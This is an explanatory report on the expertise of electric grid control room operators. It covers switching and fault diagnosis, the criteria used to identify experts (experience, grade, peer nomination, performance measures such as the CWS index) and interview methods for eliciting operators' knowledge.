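# Operator Expertise in Electric Grid Control Rooms: Defining It, Measuring It and Designing Automation Around It

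## What operators do in a grid control room

An electric grid control room is where a power company monitors its part of the electricity network and directs changes to it, day and night. The people who do this work are called operators, or at some companies controllers or dispatchers. They follow measurements and alarms, work out what has failed and why, direct the opening and closing of switches, and keep field crews safe during work on the lines. Operator expertise is the knowledge and skill that lets a person do this well, especially in situations that no written procedure quite fits. It matters to companies because they are handing more routine work to software and expect operators to take over when the software fails.

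### Transmission and distribution

The transmission network carries power at high voltage over long distances, from large power plants to regional networks. The distribution network takes it from there, at lower voltages, to homes and businesses. In many countries different companies run the two. Sweden has one transmission company and about 170 distribution companies, according to Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology on how operators' work is changing. (The industry calls these companies "system operators", which invites confusion. The operator is the person.)

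A transmission operator manages the high-voltage lines and, in many control rooms, the balance between generation and consumption, which must match from moment to moment to keep the system's frequency from drifting. The Nordic control rooms that Svensson surveyed split this work among several people. Balancing engineers hold the frequency within limits, switching engineers reconfigure the network for maintenance or after a disturbance, power system analysts recalculate how much power the lines can safely carry, and an engineer on duty oversees the work. Together they talk to power plants, distribution companies and neighbouring control rooms. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) studied transcripts from a blackout and found that operators phoned other control rooms to build or check their understanding of the grid, even for information that displays could have supplied.

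Distribution operators work mainly with field staff. *Electric Utility Distribution and Operations* (Davis, 2026) describes the usual division of labour at a US utility. Staff in a "trouble truck" respond to outages and make minor repairs, line crews do the heavy rebuilding, and a supervisor coordinates them. The operators, whom field staff call "the desk", monitor and control the system. The trouble truck staff can handle a routine outage largely by themselves, but the operators keep control of the switching on which a crew's safety depends.

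### What the screens show

The basic tool in both kinds of control room is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which brings in measurements and alarms from the equipment and sends out the operator's commands. One Nordic operator told Svensson that many events arrive with the same priority, so it is hard to know which to react to. The problem gets worse after a major disturbance. The G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future*, which draws on six organisations that run transmission systems, including those of California, Texas and Ireland, describes a flood of data from separate systems. Operators have to switch between displays to piece the event together, which takes time even for experienced ones.

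Operators use a single-line diagram to see how grid equipment is connected. It shows each three-phase circuit as one line, with symbols for the breakers, switches and transformers along it. Distribution operators long worked from a simplified version on paper. The EPRI Journal's *Distribution Control Center 2.0* (2023) reports that many now have a distribution management system, which combines the diagram with a full electrical model of the network.

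Transmission operators also rely on two calculations. State estimation starts from the fact that meters are noisy, sometimes wrong and never everywhere. It looks for the set of voltages across the network, call it x, that best fits all the measurements at once. In the standard version the computer minimises

J(x) = Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(x)]² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is what that meter ought to read if the network were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, so that good meters count for more. The result is one consistent picture, including places that have no meter, and a reading that fits badly stands out as suspect.

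Contingency analysis uses that picture to calculate what would happen if a given line, transformer or generator failed. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each rated for 100 megawatts and each carrying 60. Neither exceeds its rating, so no alarm sounds, but if one fails, the other has to carry about 120. The analysis runs through a long list of such failures and warns the operator while there is still time to shift generation or change the switching. Companies commonly plan to survive the loss of any single element, which engineers call the N-1 standard, and some also plan for double failures when storms or fires are on the way. Because contingency analysis starts from the estimated state, a bad estimate makes its results unreliable too.

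### A planned switching job

Switching means opening and closing devices to isolate part of the network or reroute power. Most of it is planned, usually for maintenance. *Human Reliability Analysis in the Electric Grid Domain* (Adams and Murchison) presents task diagrams for planned and unplanned switching, which researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built from interviews with distribution operators in Vermont. In planned switching, a crew makes a request, the operator sends switching orders, SCADA or the crew operates the switches, the crew does its work, and the area comes back online.

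A utility's own manual shows what this involves in practice. Snohomish PUD's *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)* gives seven steps for taking a motor-operated switch on a 115,000-volt line out of service:

1. The field employee sends a switching request to the control centre.
2. The operator reviews the request, confirms the exact location and checks that the network can accommodate it. **The main decision falls here.** The operator then opens the switch through SCADA, or orders someone to open it by hand, and orders the motor uncoupled, locked and tagged.
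3. The employee checks on site that the switch is open, uncouples the motor, locks the switch, hangs a safety card on it and reports back.
4. The operator continues with the switching order and issues a clearance, the formal permission to work on the isolated equipment. **This is a second decision, since a life may depend on it.**
5. The employee tests that the equipment is dead, grounds it where necessary and makes the repair. The employee then releases the clearance and confirms that people, tools and personal grounds are all clear.
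6. The operator orders the cards removed and the switch unlocked, recoupled and closed. **The decision is whether it is safe to re-energise.**
7. The employee carries this out and confirms that the switch is back to normal.

The decisions are inferred from what each step commits the operator to, because the manual does not label them. In most of the other steps, each party confirms what the other has done. The check in step 2 can still take some thought, because customers on the isolated section need power from somewhere else. Vermont Electric Cooperative's *VEC Control Center* describes operators transferring load before crews start planned work. When crews work on live lines, Davis explains, the desk approves a "hazard" mode that disables automatic reclosing, so a line that trips does not re-energise with a worker on it.

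### An unplanned one

An unplanned job begins with an event such as a tree falling on a line, an animal bridging two conductors or a car hitting a pole. In one example, two feeders (distribution lines leaving a substation) meet at a switch that normally stays open, and Feeder 1 also has a switching device halfway along. A tree falls on the half of Feeder 1 nearer the substation. The breaker at the substation opens automatically, and every customer on Feeder 1 loses power.

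The operator first has to **decide what has happened and where**. The evidence may be a SCADA alarm, smart meter signals or calls from customers. The operator sends a crew to patrol the line, and the crew's report narrows down the problem and its location. Next the operator has to **decide what to isolate**, here by opening the device at the midpoint, and then **decide whether and how to reroute power**. Closing the switch between the feeders would supply the far half of Feeder 1 from Feeder 2, if Feeder 2 can carry the extra load. Once the crew has made the repair, the operator has to **decide when it is safe to restore** the normal arrangement.

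All of these choices depend on the first. If the tree were lying on the far half, closing the switch would connect a healthy feeder to the fault and could black out its customers as well. The operator could carry out each switching step correctly and still make the outage bigger. In the unplanned job, the operator therefore has to diagnose the fault as well as follow procedure. Adams and Murchison observe that this job has more steps and more decision points than the planned one, and that an operator can go wrong by misreading the cause, choosing the wrong remedy, or carrying out the right one badly.

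The device that opens is not always where the fault is. *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Stamber and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs an outage at Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility, in which a device further down the line failed and the breaker upstream of it opened automatically. Operators made their first remote switching move about an hour and a quarter later, and service was back after roughly two and a quarter hours. During an outage, customers and the police also call to press for a restoration time. Operators may also have no switching order to follow. Those at the same company told Adams and Hannigan (2016), in *Defining Expertise in the Electric Grid Control Room*, that an advanced operator can write one on the spot in an emergency.

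Most of this detail comes from Vermont, and much of it from one company with two control rooms and 14 operators. The basic sequence probably holds elsewhere, since Davis describes much the same one for US utilities generally. Operators and crews elsewhere may well divide the work differently.

### Assessment, awareness and cues

Researchers use the term *situational assessment* for working out what state the network is in and why. For example, an operator might compare a breaker alarm with the addresses of six callers and conclude that the line is down just past the school.

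The resulting understanding is called *situation awareness*. Svensson uses the standard three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. For the operator dealing with the fallen tree, this means knowing that the breaker is open, that the fault is on the first half of the feeder, and that Feeder 2 can take the extra customers now but perhaps not at six o'clock, when many people are cooking.

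A *cue* is a learned link in memory between a feature the operator sees and an event it signals. When a device opens and closes repeatedly on a windy afternoon, an operator who has seen this before may suspect that a branch is touching the line. A newcomer sees the same alarms but hasn't learned the link. Burnham and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any source of information an operator tracks during an outage. Their list is still a good guide to where cues come from. It includes SCADA alarms (some of them nuisances), phones, radio, weather, the control board, security cameras, e-mail, co-workers and the time of day, which helps in predicting load.

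Operators get much of their awareness of the grid second-hand. They have an abstract view of the whole network, while field crews see little beyond the damage in front of them, such as a broken pole. Burnham and colleagues found that operators and crews depend on each other from the first detection of a fault to full restoration. In *Situation Awareness and Automation in the Electric Grid Control Room*, Adams, Cole and colleagues concluded that situation awareness contributes a great deal to successful operations. This is plausible, but it rests on interviews with operators, and the researchers still planned to measure awareness during real work.

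### Automation that acts and software that advises

Some grid automation acts without operator approval. A protection relay measures current and voltage, and when the values indicate a fault, it trips a circuit breaker faster than a person could intervene. A fuse does a similar job by melting. A recloser opens and then closes again, because many faults clear by themselves. On the transmission side, automatic generation control has for many years adjusted power plants to hold the frequency steady. Operators usually learn of such actions afterwards, when they have to make sense of a changed network. At the US utility ComEd, automation reconfigures whole circuits after a fault, and engineers check the record of each event, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Inside ComEd's operational analysis with distribution automation*.

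Advisory software leaves the choice to a person. In the industry use case *System Operator Identifies, Locates, Isolates and Restores Service*, the program lists the valid switching options and the impact of each, and commands go out to the equipment only after the operator selects an option.

Burnham and colleagues describe modern reclosers that a utility can run as plain remote switches, as part of a system that proposes a restoration plan for the operator to approve, or as independent devices that reroute power themselves. The second setting requires the operator to judge a plan before any switching happens, while the third requires them to notice and understand switching that has already happened. The G-PST Consortium reports that automated advice is still limited in transmission control rooms, where operators mostly develop, simulate and carry out their decisions themselves.

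### How the work is changing

Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so the balance between generation and consumption is harder to predict. Rooftop solar sits behind the customer's meter, so it hides part of the real demand on sunny days. When generation falls badly short, operators can cut off some distribution feeders to save the rest of the system, but this now disconnects the solar panels on those feeders too and may make the shortage worse. Batteries help because they can respond very quickly to a fall in frequency, but someone has to track their charge.

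Large new loads give operators another task. Engineers used to study a new connection once and then, in Davis's phrase, "set it and forget it". With newer dynamic connections, operations staff can adjust how much power a large customer draws, or a local generator feeds in, in real time as grid conditions change. They therefore have "three minutes or 30 minutes", as an engineer told the EPRI Journal, to make decisions that planners used to make over months.

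The recent shift from monitoring to action that Svensson's thesis describes seems real for operators who balance the system, but it is unproven for those who do the switching. The evidence is thinner than the thesis's summary suggests. It consists of 18 interviews across hydropower, nuclear power and transmission, plus 15 questionnaires from Nordic transmission control rooms, and the wording comes from one hydropower interviewee, who said "we have probably shifted from less monitoring to more action". Transmission interviewees did describe more dynamic work, but one balancing engineer wrote that wind power requires *more* monitoring, and the switching engineers reported no change in their tasks.

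Balancing is also the task whose timing has changed most. The Nordic market has moved from 60-minute to 15-minute trading and settlement periods, and one operator wrote that nobody could repeat the current manual work every 15 minutes. Automation is the obvious answer, and Svensson expects it to move operators back towards monitoring.

### The operator as fallback

Another of Svensson's respondents described the role that remains for operators: "our role is to take over when it fails to deliver". The G-PST Consortium plans a similar role. It would automate routine and rule-based work, including ordinary switching, and leave operators to handle diagnosis, emergencies and automation that goes wrong. Operators would then act less often but on harder problems. PNNL notes that investigations of large blackouts often blame "the three T's: Trees, Training, and Tools". Operators who serve as a fallback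 need their training most when the tools have failed.

In a 2016 simulator session with Green Mountain Power operators, Burnham and colleagues saw an operator follow a plan that belonged to a different scenario. A technical error had caused the restoration software to offer the plan, which involved switching at a location unrelated to the outage. The operator took several minutes to notice, then undid the changes and started on the real fault. This was a single trial, and the participants had only recently learned to use the software. But the operator was probably not a novice, because the only trial the researchers list as discarded for an incorrect plan belonged to a participant they had rated high in expertise.

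## Deciding who counts as an expert

The definition of expertise used in that simulator session came from interviews with operators at the same company, so the ratings are only as good as those interviews. Companies rely on a definition like this when they decide who may run the desk alone at night, as do researchers when they compare experts with novices.

Four common criteria for expertise are years of experience, job grade, nomination by colleagues, and measured performance. The first three are easy to collect and tend to identify the same operators as experts. Measured performance is much harder to collect and often identifies different operators.

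### The Vermont interviews

Adams and Hannigan asked staff at Green Mountain Power what makes an expert operator. They interviewed 13 operators (eight in the Rutland control room and five in Colchester), three managers and one human resources officer. The operators' experience ranged from about two months to 37 years, with a mean of 15.7 years. The interviews were part of a larger project reported by Burnham and colleagues, who call it the first study to characterise expertise in a distribution control room.

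The company has four grades of operator: apprentice, 3C, 2C and 1C, which is the highest. To reach 1C, an operator takes a written test of multiple-choice questions, problems and schematics to draw, followed by a more detailed oral test. The operator also has to handle complex tasks under less and less supervision. Some managers ask 1C operators whether a junior colleague is ready to move up.

Several of the eleven interview questions were directly about what an expert is. The interviewees mentioned hands-on experience, earlier work in the field, deep knowledge of the network and exposure to many kinds of events. They associated experts with the task of complex switching. They said an expert can absorb a large volume of data and respond correctly, stays "calm, cool and collected" under pressure, adapts, handles several tasks at once and navigates the computer system quickly. The colleagues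 they named as experts had a strong academic or practical background, had spent a long time in the control room and had seen many events.

Other questions covered the differences between grades. One was how comfortable the operator would be sketching an area of the subtransmission line, which carries power at intermediate voltages between the transmission network and distribution substations. A 1C would be very comfortable, a 2C should be able to draw a less detailed sketch before promotion, and a 3C could not draw one. Everyone uses SCADA data, but a 1C takes it in faster than a 3C. An operator with a basic understanding knows how electricity works and roughly how the system fits together, while one with an advanced understanding knows the power flows and voltage levels, can predict what will happen when a particular breaker opens, and can act without supervision.

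The interviewees thought that an operator's expertise in customer service, electrical principles, safety and equipment types would carry over to a different control room, but that detailed knowledge of the particular network would not.

On average, respondents said an operator becomes an expert 4.7 years after reaching 1C. Adams and Hannigan translate this into 7 to 9 years in the control room, which implies that operators take roughly two to four years to reach 1C.

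This is a useful account of what operators at one company respect in each other, but it is a weak definition of expertise because the study has no performance data. Nobody checked whether the people who met the description diagnosed faults more accurately or restored power sooner. Even the sketch, the most concrete marker in the study, was a question about comfort rather than a test. A company could easily turn it into a test by having operators draw the area and scoring the result against the single-line diagram. Calmness is harder to score, because an operator may look calm either from having understood the fault or from having missed it.

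Burnham and colleagues believe, based on informal interviews at several other utilities, that the findings represent distribution control rooms generally. They may be right, but that would only show that operators elsewhere hold the same opinions.

### Years of experience

Years of experience are easy to count and hard to dispute, and experience is necessary for expertise. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance* (Ericsson, 2006) reviews research on expertise in many fields and finds no objective evidence of anyone reaching a high level without long experience. Chess players, for example, have typically needed about ten years before they could win international tournaments.

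Experience alone does not make someone an expert. In Ericsson's account, most professionals start out under supervision, become independent, and then stay at about the same level for the rest of their careers, while some get worse. For example, general physicians became less accurate and less consistent at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they had been out of training.

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, explain the plateau by distinguishing work from deliberate practice. In deliberate practice, learners do activities designed to improve their performance, working on a particular weakness, getting immediate feedback and trying again. Paid work offers little of this, because mistakes have consequences and people fall back on methods they trust. A baseball batter may see 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour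 game, of which one or two test a given weakness, but can face several hundred in a practice session of the same length. People who have reached a plateau can sometimes still improve. Typesetters with around ten years' experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when offered a bonus for doing so.

Working in a control room is more like playing a game than practicing for one. An operator could do planned switching for years and face a very difficult fault only a handful of times. Feedback is also incomplete. When a crew finds the tree that caused a fault, the operator learns whether the suspected location was right, but nobody learns whether a different switching plan would have restored power sooner.

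Counting hours of deliberate practice instead of years won't identify the experts in a control room, and the evidence for using those hours as a measure of expertise is mixed. The 1993 study compared student violinists using estimates of their past practice made from memory, as Macnamara and Maitra (2019) note in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, which reports their attempt to replicate it. A meta-analysis, *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), found that deliberate practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The figure for professions could mean that practice hardly matters at work, or that few professionals do much deliberate practice and studies measure their performance badly.

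All of this comes from other occupations, but years of experience also did not predict grid operators' scores on a test of cue utilisation. In their slides, Adams and Hannigan cite Ericsson's warning that experience doesn't necessarily predict expert achievement, but they still used a threshold in years.

It is also unclear which years should count toward the threshold. Burnham and colleagues report that the operator with 37 years had spent them at the company, but some of that time may not have been at the desk. If other operators' totals also include field work, the mean of 15.7 years is not comparable with 7 to 9 years in the control room.

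### Job grade

Grade is a better sign of expertise than years of experience because someone has assessed the operator's ability. At Green Mountain Power, an operator graded 1C has passed written and oral tests and has shown that they can work alone.

Research in health care gives some support for this. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* examined judgements about whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. People with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, compared with 73.1% for those with short work experience. Qualification and confidence in one's own diagnosis significantly affected accuracy, but years of work experience did not. A wound-care qualification is not the same as an operator's grade, but the result suggests that employers can learn something from specialised training that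 they can't learn from length of service.

Grades are less helpful at the top of the scale. A 1C promoted last month has the same title as one with thirty years' service, though the Vermont interviewees clearly thought that the years after promotion mattered. Burnham and colleagues are inconsistent about when a 1C becomes an expert. They treat "First-Class" and "expert" as equivalent in one passage, but in the interviews, expertise comes 4.7 years after promotion.

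A grade can also become out of date. Weiss and Shanteau (2012), in *Decloaking the privileged expert*, describe professionals who gain expert status through education or experience and whose work nobody then checks to see whether they still merit it. They trace this to a mistaken belief that expertise generalises, and they propose certificates that cover a specific task, depend on performance and expire. The Vermont operators' answer about local knowledge suggests a similar problem. When a 1C moves to another company, or perhaps just to an unfamiliar part of the same network, they keep the title, but some of the knowledge behind it no longer applies.

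### Nomination by colleagues

Asking operators which of their colleagues are experts may not reliably identify the best performers, even though operators who share a control room see each other work. Ericsson notes that in other fields, people whom their peers nominate as experts sometimes turn out to perform unexceptionally. Highly experienced programmers did not always beat computer science students on programming tasks, and wine experts did only slightly better than regular wine drinkers in blind tastings.

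In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested nomination directly. They ran six workshops with 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer factual questions in their field. Then everyone answered the questions, discussed them and answered again.

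The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 overall. Peer ratings also correlated with years of experience, at between 0.49 and 0.84 depending on the workshop. In some workshops most people had never met, and they based their ratings on introductions that took about a minute each.

Peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across six workshops with two rounds of answers each, none of the twelve correlations between ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues are right to call the relationship weak, but it may not be zero. After discussion, higher-rated people tended to be more accurate in five of the six workshops, though in one of those the tendency was negligible. The workshops had 13 to 25 people each, too few to detect a modest relationship.

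Operators probably judge their colleagues on better evidence than a one-minute introduction, since they hear each other on the phone with crews and take over each other's half-finished switching orders. But the Vermont interviewees cited background, time in the control room and number of events as reasons for their nominations, and those are roughly the things that impressed Burgman's participants. If people nominate colleagues because of their years and grade, we should expect years, grade and nominations to agree, so their agreement doesn't confirm that any of them is right.

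### Measured performance

Ericsson proposes identifying experts by whether they repeatedly perform better on tasks that represent the work, rather than by reputation. To compare chess players, a researcher shows them all the same position from a real game and asks for the best move. A grid version could pause a scenario just after the breaker opens on Feeder 1. Every operator would get the same alarms and customer calls, and would say where the fault probably is and which switch to operate next.

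A cheaper option is to use outages that have already happened. Burnham and colleagues collected records of 14,776 outages at Green Mountain Power between August 2014 and October 2015. For those from 11 January 2015 onwards, they also knew whether an operator labelled "expert" had been on shift. They added up the hours that customers spent without power:

| Expert on shift | Mean customer-hours lost | Standard deviation | Mean duration |
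|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole outage | 76 | 356 | 1.8 hours |
| For part of it | 156 | 765 | 5.2 hours |
| Not at all | 91 | 399 | 1.7 hours |

These figures may help a company plan its shifts, but they can't show which operators are good. Outages with an expert present for only part of the time have the worst figures, probably because a long outage is more likely to run past a shift change and fall into that group, whatever the operators do. The gap between 76 and 91 favours having an expert present throughout over having none, but it is small next to the spread, and the average outage was slightly longer with an expert present throughout. Weather, the cause of the fault and the distance a crew has to drive also affect the result.

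Adams and Hannigan planned a simulator experiment to give a fairer comparison. *To Err is Human* (Burnham, 2016) lists its hypotheses, including that experts would restore power faster and make fewer decision errors than non-experts. The experiment took place between 28 June and 1 July 2016. Six operators, three rated high in expertise and three rated low, each worked through five simulated outages.

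The results did not match the prediction about speed. Only one participant was both rated high in expertise and familiar with the part of the network in the scenarios, and that person was slower than average every time. The only participant who was faster than average every time was rated low in both expertise and familiarity.

There are at least two explanations. All the operators had only recently learned the software, and the slowest participant had the most trouble navigating it. That participant also made sure they understood every suggestion from the automation before acting on it. Interviews afterwards did not establish which mattered more. A participant with a low expertise rating handled the software best but sometimes worked so fast that they made mistakes. If operators are scored on speed, those who take longer because they are checking that the plan fits the fault will score worse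 for good practice.

In their analysis, Burnham and colleagues report a "slight suggestion" that expertise lengthens restoration times, but say it is not statistically significant. In their conclusions, they present this as a finding that expertise is "inversely correlated with performance when automation is present", which a sample of six people can't support. One of the three high-rated operators was among the fastest, although the researchers had to discard two of that person's five trials. The experiment therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the interview definition.

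### Scoring judgement without an answer key

Sometimes an operator's judgment can be compared with a right answer, as when the crew finds the tree, but often there is no right answer. Nobody can look up exactly how urgent a low-voltage complaint was compared with a failed communications link. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* argues more generally that the fields where experts work seldom have a "gold standard", and that this is why people need experts there.

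Weiss and Shanteau's answer is the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which they set out in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. It starts from two things any expert judge must do: respond differently to cases that differ, and respond similarly to cases that are alike. The tester presents a set of cases more than once and calculates

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between the ratings of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case. For k cases, each rated n times, the usual calculation is

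discrimination = n Σ (mᵢ − m)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = Σ Σ (xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)² / [k(n − 1)]

where xᵢⱼ is the j-th rating of case i, mᵢ is the operator's average rating for that case and m is their average over all cases.

Suppose three operators rate the urgency of four events from 1 to 10, then rate them again a few weeks later. The events and numbers are invented.

| Event | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
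|---|---|---|---|
| Live wire down outside a school | 9, 8 | 7, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Feeder out, 900 homes without power | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Voltage slightly low on one street | 3, 2 | 4, 7 | 7, 8 |
| Alarm from a sensor known to be faulty | 1, 1 | 3, 5 | 9, 9 |
| **CWS** | **92** | **0.55** | **92** |

Operator A's average ratings for the four events are 8.5, 6, 2.5 and 1, and the overall average is 4.5. Discrimination is therefore 2 × (16 + 2.25 + 4 + 12.25) / 3 = 23. A's two ratings of each event differ by one point for two events and are identical for the other two, so inconsistency is 1/4 = 0.25. The score is 23/0.25 = 92.

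Operator B's average ratings all fall between 4 and 6, so discrimination is only 1.5. B also often rates the same event differently, which gives an inconsistency of 2.75. The score is 1.5/2.75, or about 0.55. B's ratings vary more for the same event than between different events, so a supervisor would learn very little from them.

Operator C scores 92, the same as A, but has the scale backwards and would send the crew to the faulty sensor while a live wire lay outside a school. The index can't detect this because it doesn't compare judgements with the right answer. In a real control room, an operator might rank every event by the number of customers affected and ignore danger to the public. That operator could discriminate sharply and very consistently between events, but on the wrong basis. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt an operator's judgement, but a high score doesn't establish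 that the judgement is good. Weiss and Shanteau call the index a "partial definition of expertise".

The score is also unstable when there are few cases. If A had rated the live wire 9 and 7 instead of 9 and 8, the score would have dropped from 92 to about 33. If A had repeated every rating exactly, inconsistency would have been zero and the score undefined. A usable test needs many more than four events and some way to stop operators from recognising a case and repeating their earlier answer, perhaps by changing the street names.

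Results on whether the index identifies experts in practice are mixed, and none of those described here come from grid operators. In realistic air traffic control simulations, higher scores went with fewer separation errors, in which aircraft come too close together. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the score.

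The geography students' results are a more serious objection to the index than the results on flight experience, because the evidence on years suggests that experience is a poor measure of expertise. The students presumably knew enough about weather to rate the scenarios sensibly and consistently without knowing how to fly through them. A grid test should therefore use cases that take an operator's knowledge to tell apart, unlike a live wire outside a school, which almost anyone can see is urgent.

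### Choosing a criterion

A reasonable rule is to use the cheapest criterion whose likely mistakes the purpose can tolerate.

For staffing an ordinary shift, the criterion for expertise is usually job grade, together with familiarity with the part of the network the operator will control. The grade shows that someone judged the operator fit to work unsupervised. It doesn't distinguish the best operator from an adequate one, but an adequate operator can handle most shifts. Outside certification, where it exists, sets only a minimum standard. When a storm is forecast, the company should also ask who has handled similar events.

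Promotion should be based on measured performance, because a mistaken promotion can last for years. Candidates should all work through the same representative faults, write a switching order under time pressure and sketch the subtransmission network. Years of experience can determine who is eligible to take these tests.

Researchers who claim to compare experts with novices should also measure participants' performance, using different tasks from the ones they are investigating. Otherwise they will find the same difference they used to form the groups. If they can't test operators beforehand, they should report years of experience, grade and nominations separately and call the participants "experienced". In a study with six participants, like the one in Vermont, one doubtful classification can change the result.

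A team designing a decision aid can use nominations to find operators to interview, since a poor choice wastes only an afternoon, but it needs stronger evidence to decide whose judgement the aid should copy. For that, the team should check each operator's accuracy on past cases with known outcomes. Where no outcome can settle the matter, it can use the CWS index to screen out erratic judges and then have other operators challenge the reasoning of those who remain, because an aid that copied a consistently mistaken judge such as Operator C would repeat the same error on every shift.

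## Finding out what experts know

Once a team has chosen which operators to interview, it has to get them to describe knowledge they rarely put into words. Asking directly reveals little. If an interviewer asks "How do you find a fault?", the operator may well answer "I look at SCADA and send a crew", which is true of every operator, good or bad. The interviewer needs to learn what this operator saw on the screen that made them send the crew to one road rather than another.

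Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide. Its questions are easier to understand with some knowledge of how experts make decisions.

### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fireground commanders, who direct the crews at a fire, and found that the commanders seldom compared options. Klein called their way of deciding *recognition-primed decision making*.

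For example, an operator who recognises the signs of a branch touching a line expects that the next strong gust may make the recloser lock out (stay open). The usual response is to send a crew and supply the customers beyond the fault from another feeder. The operator imagines carrying out this plan and, if the other feeder would overload at six o'clock, adjusts it, perhaps by moving only half the customers. If no adjustment works, the operator drops the plan and tries the next one that comes to mind, without ever listing several plans and scoring them against each other.

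An operator who relies on recognition may recognise the wrong thing. At PNNL, Greitzer and Podmore (2008) adapted Klein's model to grid operators in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* and added a check before the operator acts. The operator weighs how much time there is, what harm a mistake would do, and how uncertain or unfamiliar the situation looks. When the stakes are high and time allows, the operator looks for gaps and conflicts in their own account of events. They might check, for example, whether the power flowing into a substation busbar equals the power flowing out. If it doesn't, one of the readings is probably wrong.

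Greitzer and Podmore also say, from their own experience of simulator sessions, that newer operators tend to close a breaker and see what happens, while experts want to think the plan through first. An expert can be quick to think of a plan and slow to commit to it, so this need not contradict a theory about fast decisions. This could also help explain why the participant with the highest ratings in the Vermont simulator session was slower than average every time. Nobody has measured this pattern in grid operators, though.

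### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

Cognitive task analysis takes a lot of time and used to require a specialist. *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (Militello and Hutton, 1998) offered a streamlined version of three interviews. Militello (2026), looking back on more than 30 years of this work, writes that the methods were for practitioners who had not studied cognitive psychology. A utility's own training staff could therefore use them.

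In the *task diagram* interview, the operator breaks a job into steps, usually three to six, and says which take judgement. For an unplanned outage, the operator might list finding the fault, isolating it, rerouting power and restoring the normal arrangement, and say that finding the fault is the hard part. The interviewer keeps the diagram shallow and uses it to decide where to spend the remaining time.

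The *knowledge audit* goes through kinds of knowledge that experts in many fields have, and asks for a real example of each. An interviewer in a control room might ask:

- Have you ever noticed something on the screen that a newer colleague missed?
- Have you ever come on shift in the middle of an event and known at once how it had started and where it was heading?
- When did you last distrust a reading, and what made you distrust it?
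- Have you ever found a better way to do a job than the usual one?

After each example, the interviewer asks which cues the operator used and why a less experienced person would find the situation difficult. The example matters more than the yes-or-no answer, because almost any operator will say that they notice things.

In the *simulation interview*, the operator works through a scenario, on paper or in a simulator, and picks out its main events. For each event, the interviewer asks what the operator would do, what they think is going on, which cues led them to think so and what mistakes a novice might make. Every operator gets the same scenario, so their answers are comparable. But operators can only use the cues that the scenario's designer included, so a scenario that omits the weather can't be used to learn how operators take weather into account.

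The interviewer then merges the answers into a table of the difficult parts of the job, with the cues, strategies and common errors for each.

### The Critical Decision Method

The Critical Decision Method examines one real event in depth. Klein's page *Critical Decision Method* describes it as a retrospective interview about non-routine events that required expert decisions, and traces it to work with fireground commanders. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) presents it as an extension of the critical incident technique, an older method for collecting accounts of important events.

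1. **Choose an incident.** It should be one that tested the operator's skill. A US government guide to the older technique, AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, advises interviewing the person who made the main decisions.
2. **Build a timeline.** The operator tells the story from beginning to end. The interviewer then goes back over it, fixes the order and times of events, and marks the points where the operator could reasonably have done something else.
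3. **Probe the decision points.** What did you see or hear? What did you think was happening? Did it remind you of an earlier event? What were you trying to achieve, and what else did you consider?
4. **Ask what-if questions.** What if that alarm had never come in? Would a new operator have done the same thing?

The questions in step 3 are about what the operator knew at the time. Greitzer and Podmore warn that a question such as "What did you fail to notice?" relies on hindsight. From the operator's point of view there may have been no failure, because nothing on the screen looked important yet.

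When the Sandia researchers used the method at Green Mountain Power, they asked for an incident that was recent or especially memorable and that operators remembered in fair detail. According to Burnham and colleagues, there also had to be SCADA data for the incident. This last condition is the most worth copying, because the interviewer can check the operators' account against the data.

### From a story to a table

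The following example shows how an interviewer turns a story into something a trainer or designer can use. The operator, the outage and the answers are invented.

The operator's first account is short:

> The recloser on Feeder 7 locked out at about twenty to six. It was blowing hard, so I reckoned a branch was down by the bridge. The crew found it there. We isolated it, I picked up the housing estate from Feeder 4, and everything was back to normal by eight.

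Nearly all the expertise is implicit in the words "by the bridge". The line beyond the recloser is three kilometres long, so the interviewer asks what pointed to that spot. The operator remembers that the recloser had opened and closed twice since three o'clock, both times in strong gusts, and that a crew had mentioned overgrown trees near the bridge a few weeks earlier. One caller had also seen a flash by the river.

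The interviewer then asks what would have happened without the two earlier operations. The operator says a car or failed equipment would have seemed just as likely, and the crew would have had to patrol the whole line from the recloser outwards. This answer shows how much the operator relied on the recloser's history, which the operator had left out of the first account.

| Decision | Cues used | Likely novice error | Information needed |
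|---|---|---|---|
| Where to send the crew | Two earlier recloser operations in gusts; flash near the river; overgrown trees by the bridge | Treats the lockout as a new event and sends the crew to the street with the most calls | The day's recloser operations beside the wind record; callers' locations on a map; recent tree reports |
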